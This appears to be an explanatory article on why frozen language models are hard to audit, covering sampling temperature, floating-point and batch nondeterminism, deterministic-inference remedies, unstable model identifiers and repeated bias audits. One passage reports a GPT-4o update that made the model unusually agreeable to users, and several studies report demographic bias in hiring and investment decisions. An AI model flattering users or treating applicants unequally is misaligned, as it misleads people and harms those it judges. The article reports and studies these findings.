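# Why frozen large language models are hard to audit

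## What is a frozen language model, and what does an audit of one claim?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its predictions come from billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text. A frozen language model is one whose weights stay fixed, no matter how many people use it.

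An auditor's findings about a frozen language model often do not hold days later, even though the model learns nothing from use. The reasons begin with how its fixed weights turn a prompt into text.

### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt is the text a user sends to the model. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run. The model scores every token in the vocabulary by how well it would continue the prompt. To do this, it turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the context vector. Each vocabulary token has its own list, which is part of the weights, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding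 the products. In a frozen model the tokens' lists stay the same but the context vector changes with the prompt, so the same weights can give different answers to different questions.

Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. It contains a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token will be. In the form given by *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models mathematically, the probability of token *i* is

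$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *z* stands for a token's score, *T* for the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

For example, a model that screens job applicants might receive a prompt containing a job description, a résumé and a request for a one-word decision. Suppose for simplicity that only three tokens are possible: "shortlist" with a score of 2, "reject" with 1 and "unsure" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the middle column of probabilities below.

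| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortlist | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| reject | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| unsure | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

A low temperature widens the top token's lead, and a very high one makes all tokens almost equally probable. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't use zero. By convention, software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. At other temperatures, it draws the token at random according to the probabilities. So with the same weights, the model rejects this applicant in about a quarter of runs at temperature 1 and about 12% at 0.5. Under greedy decoding it should never reject the applicant, though small numerical differences between runs can change even that.

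The software produces a longer answer by repeating this step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, with the prompt "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. The software adds "all" to the text, and the model computes new probabilities, which now put "the" first at 0.77. If the software had drawn a different word, the model would have computed all later probabilities from a different text. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible continuations of twenty tokens when the model has 50,000 tokens to choose from. No auditor can read them all, so every test of a model's outputs covers only a sample.

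Nothing in this loop changes the weights. Worked examples in a prompt can improve the answers, which is called "in-context learning", but Jurafsky and Martin point out that only the context and the network's intermediate numbers (its activations) change.

### The weights and the service around them

Most users never handle the weights. They use an identifier, which is a name or version string, to reach a model hosted on a company's computers. The answer depends on the whole serving configuration, which includes the weights, system prompt, filters, settings, software and hardware. The system prompt is an instruction that the operator places before the user's text, normally out of the user's sight. In the screening example, an operator could add the line "prefer candidates with recent experience" to the system prompt, which would change who gets interviews even though the model is still frozen.

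Hydari and Iqbal state that a model's output is fully determined by its weights, the text it receives, the decoding method, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment in which the program runs. Freezing the model fixes only its weights.

Frozen weights are still valuable to an auditor. Anyone with the weights file can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one digit of the file changes. They can publish the hash, keep a copy of the file, and a year later run the same tests on a model they can prove is the same. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has released the weights, others can download it and check the result themselves. If it is closed-weight, outsiders have only the company's word that a model identifier still refers to the same weights as last month.

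What an auditor can examine depends heavily on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activations. Most outside testing today is black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies.

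### What makes a test an audit

An audit is an examination, by someone other than the developer, of whether a stated claim about a model is true, based on evidence that others can check. In a benchmark run, a model answers a fixed set of questions and receives a score. The developer can do this alone, without a claim to test. "The model got 81% of the résumé questions right" would be a benchmark result, while "The screening service treats equally qualified applicants alike, whatever race their names suggest" is a claim that an auditor would have to check. A benchmark can supply part of the evidence, but Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that tests on prepared data before release give only a narrow view of a system that will later be exposed to real users, other software and shifting data.

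Some writers also count a company's internal reviews as audits. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) considered internal audits but favoured external ones, because internal auditors risk colluding with the people they examine and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business.

Their paper also gave the field an early framework, which divides audits into three layers. A governance audit examines the company's procedures, its incentives and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model after its initial training, but before anyone adapts it to a particular job, for properties such as performance, robustness and truthfulness. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including its effects on people after launch. Results from one layer inform the others, so a weakness found in the model becomes something to check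 in the product. Auditors need less access at each successive layer, from full access to the company's documents and staff for a governance audit to, in many cases, only black-box testing for an application audit.

Mökander and colleagues placed discrimination mainly at the application layer, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. In the screening example, freezing the model fixes what the model audit examines, but the harm that most people worry about arises at the application layer, where prompts, cut-off scores and job descriptions can all change. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole system from a test of one component.

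### The five parts of a finding

Suppose an auditor reports that a screening service, as configured on 3 March, shortlisted applicants at the same rate whatever race their names suggested. The auditor explains that the test used 5,000 pairs of résumés for office jobs, counted an answer as positive if its first word was "shortlist", and would very probably have detected a gap of more than two percentage points. This finding specifies an object, a property, a set of inputs, a scoring method and a degree of confidence. Shortening it to "the model is not racially biased" removes all five, along with most of the justification. Each of the five can also go wrong separately, even if the model's weights don't change.

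The object of an audit's claim is the easiest part to get wrong. A vendor can move its service to a newer model without changing the weights of either model, and the old finding may then no longer apply. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of fourteen models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations. The older bias favoured White applicants, while models from 2024 onwards showed either no gap or a gap of up to about three percentage points in favour of Black applicants. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the later models favoured women or neither. An employer relying on an audit of the older model would have been watching for a bias that the newer models either did not show or showed in reverse.

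The word "bias" covers several properties. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each in two recruiter roles, on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. The male versions received a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by roughly 1% to 3%, but the lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. An auditor who looked only at the job lists would have reported almost no bias. The versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and this accounted for a good part of the salary gap.

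Sometimes the parties disagree about how to define the property being audited. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool (not a language model) that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implied the same risk for everyone. Both were correct about the same data, but they were using different definitions of "fair", and further testing could not have settled which definition to use.

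An audit's result depends on its inputs, because a model can pass on simple prompts and fail on realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added details a real employer might include: a company name, a paragraph about its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Both tests used the same models, so differences between models cannot explain the change.

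By contrast, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests with deliberately minimal prompts to five newer models. They found no racial or gender gap in hiring, lending or medical triage that survived correction for the number of comparisons. The two audits used different models, prompts and measures, so neither result refutes the other.

An audit's result also depends on how it scores the model's responses. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built résumés with known qualifications and removed or added some of them. For a software engineering job, one model's average score out of 100 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, and rose to 81.2 when three desirable ones were added. When asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted every version every time. An audit would therefore find that the model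 responds to missing qualifications if it used the scores, but not if it used the decisions, which are what an applicant would feel. The choice of cut-off also matters, because the score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the four models in the study.

Readers of an audit often cannot see choices of this kind. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own tests of two models on five safety benchmarks and found that details of the test software alone could produce a conclusion. None of their results qualified as confirmed under a six-point check. This is a small case study, as they acknowledge, but few auditors publish such re-examinations of their own work.

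Press releases tend to omit the level of confidence behind a claim. "We found no bias" can mean that there is none worth mentioning, or that the test was too small to detect it. In their first round of hiring tests, in which models ranked four candidates, Vohra and Ravikiran detected no penalty for Black applicants, but their margin of error was wide enough to hide a penalty of 0.067 of a place in the ranking. An earlier study of charitable aid had found a ranking penalty of that size for Asian claimants, its largest for any group, and none for Black claimants. After collecting 12,000 more ranked entries, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out any hiring penalty above 0.052. A summary would report "no significant difference" for hiring, lending and triage alike, but for lending and triage they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 of a place, so a penalty of 0.067 could exist there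 undetected.

Confidence in an audit's findings also declines over time. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Some uncertainty is present from the start. Roy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes chance from the arithmetic above, but still sent each résumé to each model twenty times to allow for variation between calls.

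## Why can a frozen model answer the same prompt differently?

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the software draws each token at random. An operator can make these draws repeatable because computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a manual page for a popular open-source program that runs language models, describes a mode in which the same prompt and seed produce the same text every time, even at a high temperature.

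At a temperature of zero there should be nothing left to control, but in practice the answers still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and got different outputs from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini about a quarter of the time, against less than a tenth for the open-weight llama3.1-8b. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) requested the same code 50 times from each of five models, with three prompt layouts. Claude Opus 4.5 returned between 3 and 10 distinct files, depending on the layout, and Mistral Medium between 42 and 50. RNJ-1, which ran locally, returned one or two. The study did not run any model both locally and on a company's servers, so the gap may partly reflect the models themselves. For the frontier models the differences were also cosmetic, in that every version scored the same on the paper's main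 measure. Still, a program that always picks the top token should have produced one file. (Some hosted reasoning models reject or ignore the temperature setting, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes, so their users can't even request greedy decoding.)

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

The remaining variation begins with rounding. A computer stores each of a model's numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. A computer that keeps three digits can store 1230 exactly, as 1.23 × 10³, but it has to round 1234 to 1230.

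Now let it add 1230, 4, 4 and 4, whose true sum is 1242. Working from left to right, it adds 4 to 1230, gets 1234 and rounds back down to 1230. The same thing happens with the second 4 and the third, so all three vanish. If it works in pairs, the first 4 still vanishes, but the other two add up to 8, and 1238 rounds up to 1240:

$$((1230+4)+4)+4 \rightarrow 1230 \qquad (1230+4)+(4+4) \rightarrow 1240$$

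Both procedures are legitimate ways to add four numbers. They differ only in where the rounding happens.

Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.008, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In 32-bit format, which holds about seven digits, both orders give the same result. A token's score is a sum of thousands of products, and the numbers in those products come from many earlier layers of similar sums, so the order of addition can matter in many places.

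### How other people's requests change the sum

Rounding wouldn't make a model's answers differ if the computer always added numbers in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes. Most later work builds on this post.

Hosted models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), each of which contains many smaller processors working in parallel. A program called a kernel carries out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices. To keep the GPU busy, the server processes requests from different users together in a batch. The fastest way to divide a kernel's additions among the smaller processors depends on the size of the batch.

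*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request runs alone, one processor would otherwise sit idle, so the kernel gives each processor two of the numbers and then combines the two partial sums. If three other requests arrive, there is enough work for both processors, so a single processor adds all four numbers in sequence. With the numbers above, the request would get 1240 if it ran alone and 1230 if it ran with the others.

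Requests join and leave the batch between one token and the next, so the batch size varies with the server's load, which a user can neither see nor control. Other people's requests can affect the answer through their number and length, which change how the kernels divide the work, but not through their wording. Caching has a similar effect. Servers often store the intermediate numbers from the earlier part of a conversation, and Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that processing 150 tokens together groups the additions differently from processing 100 first and then the other 50.

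The server lacks batch invariance, meaning that a request's numerical result can depend on how many other requests share its batch. It can still be deterministic, in that the same set of requests, arriving in the same way, would always produce the same answers. But each user sees answers vary, because no user can reproduce everyone else's traffic.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, parallel processing itself is usually not the cause, though it is more commonly blamed. Some GPU programs do add numbers in a random order, because thousands of threads work on a sum at once and each adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an atomic add. But a language model's forward pass (the computation that turns a prompt into token scores) normally contains no atomic adds, because kernel designers have found other methods that are about as fast. The lab's post includes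 a short program that multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same result down to the last bit. The lab also notes that servers without GPUs have the batch-size problem.

The thread account is right in some cases. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an H100 GPU with no other requests in the batch, and still got different texts until they switched off one vendor-supplied kernel for the attention step. They did not establish what happens inside that kernel. *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation for vLLM, another widely used program for running models, mentions that atomic adds can also occur when the operator attaches LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. An auditor who controls the hardware should therefore test whether a request run alone always produces the same output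 before attributing differences to the batch.

The distinction matters for an audit because random thread timing would add similar noise at any hour, whereas batch size changes with traffic. An auditor who runs every test on a quiet Sunday night may therefore be testing under numerical conditions that few weekday users encounter.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences don't visibly change the output. If one token has a probability of 0.9, a small error won't change its rank. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small error can change which one ranks first. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which two runs of the same model wrote the same text, then assigned different probabilities to the next token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most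 probable token, so the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have".

Qi and colleagues traced a similar flip to the 280th step of an answer, where one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5. Adjacent bfloat16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step is enough to explain the drop.

Once one token differs between two runs, the model is continuing two different texts, and they rarely match again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then ran them again under a load of six requests per second, generating 512 tokens for each. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some answers matched throughout. But after the first difference, most of the answers that diverged matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

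Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The larger group then split repeatedly at later near-ties between candidate tokens. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

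That first split was harmless because both birthplaces are correct, but a split in the screening example might not be. The decision there is one word, so no later text can diverge. Even so, if the model gives "shortlist" and "reject" almost equal scores, the applicant could get either verdict depending on how busy the server was.

### How far the results move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores in four open-weight models of seven or eight billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Each model answered the same questions under greedy decoding in twelve configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated the tests in bfloat16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with more bits for the digits and fewer for the exponent than bfloat16) and in 32-bit format. The table shows the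 standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | bfloat16 | FP16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
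| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The often-repeated figure of 9.15 points is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each answer moves the score by 3.33 points, and 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three questions. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The reasoning models usually varied more than the others, as one would expect if longer answers pass through more near-ties.

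The scores also don't reflect most of the variation in the text, because many answers that diverge still reach the same result. In bfloat16, the first reasoning model's answers diverged at some point on 99.6% of the MATH500 problems. In 32-bit format, the figure was 5.8% according to the paper's appendix, but 2.2% according to its main text.

Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware as well as the batch, so their spread is a poor guide to how much one service's answers would vary from hour to hour. Xin and colleagues held the hardware fixed and varied only the load. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B with 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all at once. Qwen3-30B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Overall accuracy hardly moved, because about as many answers changed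 from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For Qwen3-30B, it stayed between 93.71% and 94.01%.

This sort of variation should have little effect on an auditor's claim about an average over many cases, such as the gap in shortlisting rates between two groups, but it may undermine a claim about a single case. If an applicant complains about a rejection and the auditor reruns the prompt to check the verdict, the model could give the opposite one even though only the traffic has changed. The variation can also affect software that acts on a model's output. Qi and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the batch altered the command a model issued to another program in 2 of 188 test queries, which is rare but might be serious if the command were a payment.

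Numerical variation continues at temperatures above zero, although sampling makes it harder to see. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that four models gave to tokens in repeated runs, and found much more variation in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 than in those near 0 or 1. The 0.245 probability of "reject" in the screening example falls in this sensitive range. In Yuan and colleagues' bfloat16 tests, however, the probability of the top token typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, which is small compared with the one-in-four chance of rejection that sampling deliberately introduces.

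### What it costs to remove the variation

The most direct remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in one fixed order whatever the batch size. These kernels are slower because no single order is fastest for both small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test. The standard software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42. The improved version therefore took 61.5% more time than the standard software, or produced 38% fewer answers per second. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, misreports this as a 61.5% loss of throughput and attributes the 1,000-run Feynman test to the smaller model, so the original is the better source for these numbers.

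Later that month, the SGLang developers added the method to their own program as a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one test, which had produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, produced only one in this mode. The mode caused an average slowdown of 34.35%, so the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

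Other groups have measured larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% when all the requests were available from the start, and by more in a live setting. With eleven requests running together, the server normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Xin and colleagues found that the average delay per token in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang was 1.67 to 10.3 times normal, depending on the program, model and workload. The worst individual cases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so an operator with spare capacity would see a smaller slowdown.

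Several groups have looked for faster alternatives to batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the shape of the batch. Their system processes each new prompt alone, then fills the batch with dummy entries while generating answers, so that the kernels always process batches of the same size. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. Qi and colleagues fix the layout only for requests that need protection from this variation.

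Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually. Outputs vary when the serving software picks a different kernel, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Their program finds the few values that determine this choice and holds them constant. Averaged over the workloads tested, this added only 4% to 17% to the normal delay per token. The program needs tuning for each kind of traffic, however, and with the wrong tuning one model took more than four times as long.

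Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 takes a different approach, generating text the fast way and checking it afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens, typically 32 to 64, with its normal fast kernels.
2. The same model processes that stretch again in a batch of fixed size, which always gives the same result.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, plus the checked token at that point, and discards the rest.
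4. Generation resumes from there, using the intermediate numbers from the check so that no error carries over.

More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction. A user can also ask for a repeatable answer on one request without slowing down the others much. In the eleven-request example, the server managed 911 tokens per second instead of 415. The advantage shrinks as more requests need checking. When Xin and colleagues compared a version of LLM-42 with their own system, making every request deterministic, LLM-42 took four to five times as long. But LLM-42 was slightly faster on a batch of long documents submitted all at once, with no more than a fifth of the requests deterministic. These comparisons come from the developers of the competing systems, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the general trend that the slowdown from determinism has shrunk quickly since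 2025.

Higher precision reduces the variation even when the order of the calculations isn't controlled. According to Yuan and colleagues, computing in 32-bit format takes about twice the memory and twice the time of bfloat16. Their compromise stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before use, which saves 34% of the memory. Neither version guarantees identical text. On the hardest set of programming problems, 24% of one reasoning model's answers and 30% of the other's still diverged somewhere in 32-bit format, although accuracy barely changed. This is probably enough for an auditor who needs stable scores, but it isn't enough for one who needs to reproduce a particular answer word for word.

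### Who can apply the remedies

Every remedy so far requires control of the server. An auditor with an open-weight model has that control, and the standard tools now include the necessary options. vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which is still in beta, and SGLang's deterministic mode are both off by default, but the operator can turn on either with one setting. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation listed only NVIDIA's H- and B-series GPUs for its mode. The current version adds older NVIDIA GPUs and hardware from AMD and Intel, along with a list of tested models that includes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

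With either program, an auditor could publish the hash of the weights, the software version, the type and number of GPUs, the prompts and the seed, and anyone with the same equipment could check the answers bit for bit. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs, because any of these can alter the arithmetic. The result would also apply only to the model as the auditor ran it, not to a company's service with other settings.

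One drawback of repeatable answers is that they can make a close decision look firm. If a borderline applicant's verdict depends on a rounding error, a deterministic server will still give the same verdict every time. Running the prompt under several batch sizes, or checking the probabilities of the top two tokens, would reveal how close the decision was.

Outsiders who use a hosted service can't choose the kernels, the number format or the batch. They can only send the same prompt many times and report how often each answer appears, as Roy and colleagues did with their twenty calls per résumé. Twenty calls cost twenty times as much as one, and they measure the variation without removing it. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging helps. For their first reasoning model on AIME'24, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 in bfloat16, the mean score had a standard deviation across configurations of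 1.72 points with 16 runs per question and 0.37 with 64. Traffic may be similar for repeats sent within a few minutes, so they may understate how much the answers vary over a week. It is sensible to spread the repeats over different hours and days and to include the variation in the audit's margin of error.

Working methods already exist for making a frozen model repeatable on known hardware, and some add little overhead. A provider could offer repeatability to outsiders as an option on individual requests, much as LLM-42 does. Without that option, an auditor who gets different answers to the same prompt on Monday and Tuesday can't tell from those answers alone whether the server was busier or the company had changed the service behind the model identifier.

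## How does an auditor know that two tests reached the same model?

An auditor who has the weights file can compare its hash with the one from the earlier test. With a hosted model, the auditor has only an identifier, such as "gpt-4.1", which the company can leave unchanged while it changes the service.

### What a model name refers to

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls an identifier a stable reference if everyone who uses it within a stated context reaches the same configuration. The context can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these, so an identifier might be stable for a week but not for a year.

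They compare this with Git, a program that tracks versions of computer code. Git computes an identifier for each saved version from its contents, so the identifier always refers to the same contents. Programmers can also attach a tag, such as "release 2", but it is stable only by convention because someone can move it to another version. A branch name normally refers to the newest version, so the version it refers to is meant to change. A dated model name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 looks as fixed as an identifier computed from contents, but it works like a tag and refers to the same model only as long as the company doesn't change it.

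An audit can therefore be accurate but useless to a later user if the same identifier now points to a different serving configuration. Frozen weights don't prevent this, since they are only one part of that configuration. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that systematically stopped it from choosing the most probable tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, even though some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters and some of the generated code had obvious syntax errors.

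Companies also change their services on purpose. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) documents two cases from this year. On 1 July, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. On 8 October, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash would now go to a different model, gemini-3.8-flash. Both companies disclosed the change on their websites, but not in the model's answers.

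Providers sometimes change a model without notice. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The models had the same names in June, but their answers to mathematics problems, coding tasks and sensitive questions had changed a great deal. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

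### What a system fingerprint can show

Responses from one of OpenAI's interfaces include a code, called the system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the answer more precisely than the model name does. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, four of them dated versions. They used one account and one prompt, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, so that only the time of the request varied.

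Every model name returned more than one fingerprint. The most stable, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37, and the most common of them appeared in 18.8% of its responses. The least stable, gpt-4.1, returned 223, and its most common appeared in only 7.2%. Even the dated version of gpt-4.1 returned 163.

Several configurations also seem to have been in use at once. Each name received 116 groups of 100 requests. Four of the six names returned more than 116 different fingerprints, so some groups must have received more than one. An auditor who sends thousands of résumés to one of these names in an afternoon is probably testing a mixture of configurations.

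The fingerprints do carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as expected if OpenAI was sending requests for the undated name to that version. But OpenAI has not published exactly what a fingerprint covers. A new one shows that something in the configuration changed, perhaps the software or the type of GPU. It does not show that the weights or the model's behavior changed, and the survey counted fingerprints without comparing the answers. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface.

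### The same audit, a year later

Someone has to repeat an audit to find out whether its result survives such changes. Facchini did this with a venture-capital task, in which a model reads a startup's pitch and its founder's profile, then decides whether to invest and how many euros to put in. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. Each model was given each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times.

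Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 calls in total. The last round added five pitches from other industries.

A year after the first round, only one of its four models was still available under its old identifier: OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a version identified by its date. Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. The table shows some of the effects measured in GPT-4.1 in the three rounds, each as a difference in the average amount invested divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

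| Effect on amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name (vs White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name (vs White American) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China (vs US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain (vs US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite degree shrank by about a fifth, from roughly €17,000 to €13,000. Facchini tested nine effects jointly and found that the pattern had changed between the two Septembers (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences at least that large would appear in about one comparison in 200. No effect changed detectably over the next five weeks.

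The evidence for any single change is much weaker. Facchini used only 36 names, and making 150 calls with the same name provides less information about founders in general than making 150 calls with different names. No individual effect changed significantly in a test that treats each name as the unit and corrects for the nine comparisons; the corrected p-value for the elite degree is 0.585. An auditor who counted every call separately would have reported that the education effect fell, but under the stricter test the fall could be due to chance.

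The 2025 records are also incomplete, because Facchini's software did not save the model string that a service returns with each answer. Billing records support the identity of the other three models, but OpenAI's no longer go back to 2025, so the original script is the only evidence that those answers came from gpt-4.1. The saved prompts from both years match byte for byte.

Facchini retested each model only once, after five weeks, which is too little to establish how much a model's results normally vary. Two of the other models changed more in those five weeks than gpt-4.1 did in a year. For Claude Fable 5.1, the elite-degree effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the returned model string stayed the same. For gpt-5.6-sol, the effect fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. The study is good evidence that gpt-4.1's overall pattern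 changed, but it can't identify the cause and is weak evidence of how much any one bias changed.

The direction of the main bias was much more stable. Elite graduates received more money in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five companies' models, so an audit that reported only that the model favours elite graduates would have remained correct for the replacements. But the form of the bias sometimes changed. The original DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave funded elite founders about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was about €9,000. An auditor who monitored only the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded a large improvement.

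### One-year audits and three-month notice

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the automated hiring tools they use. The result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini compared that year with the notice companies promise before withdrawing a model and the notice they actually gave for the models in the study.

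| Company | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (gpt-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (mistral-large-2411) |
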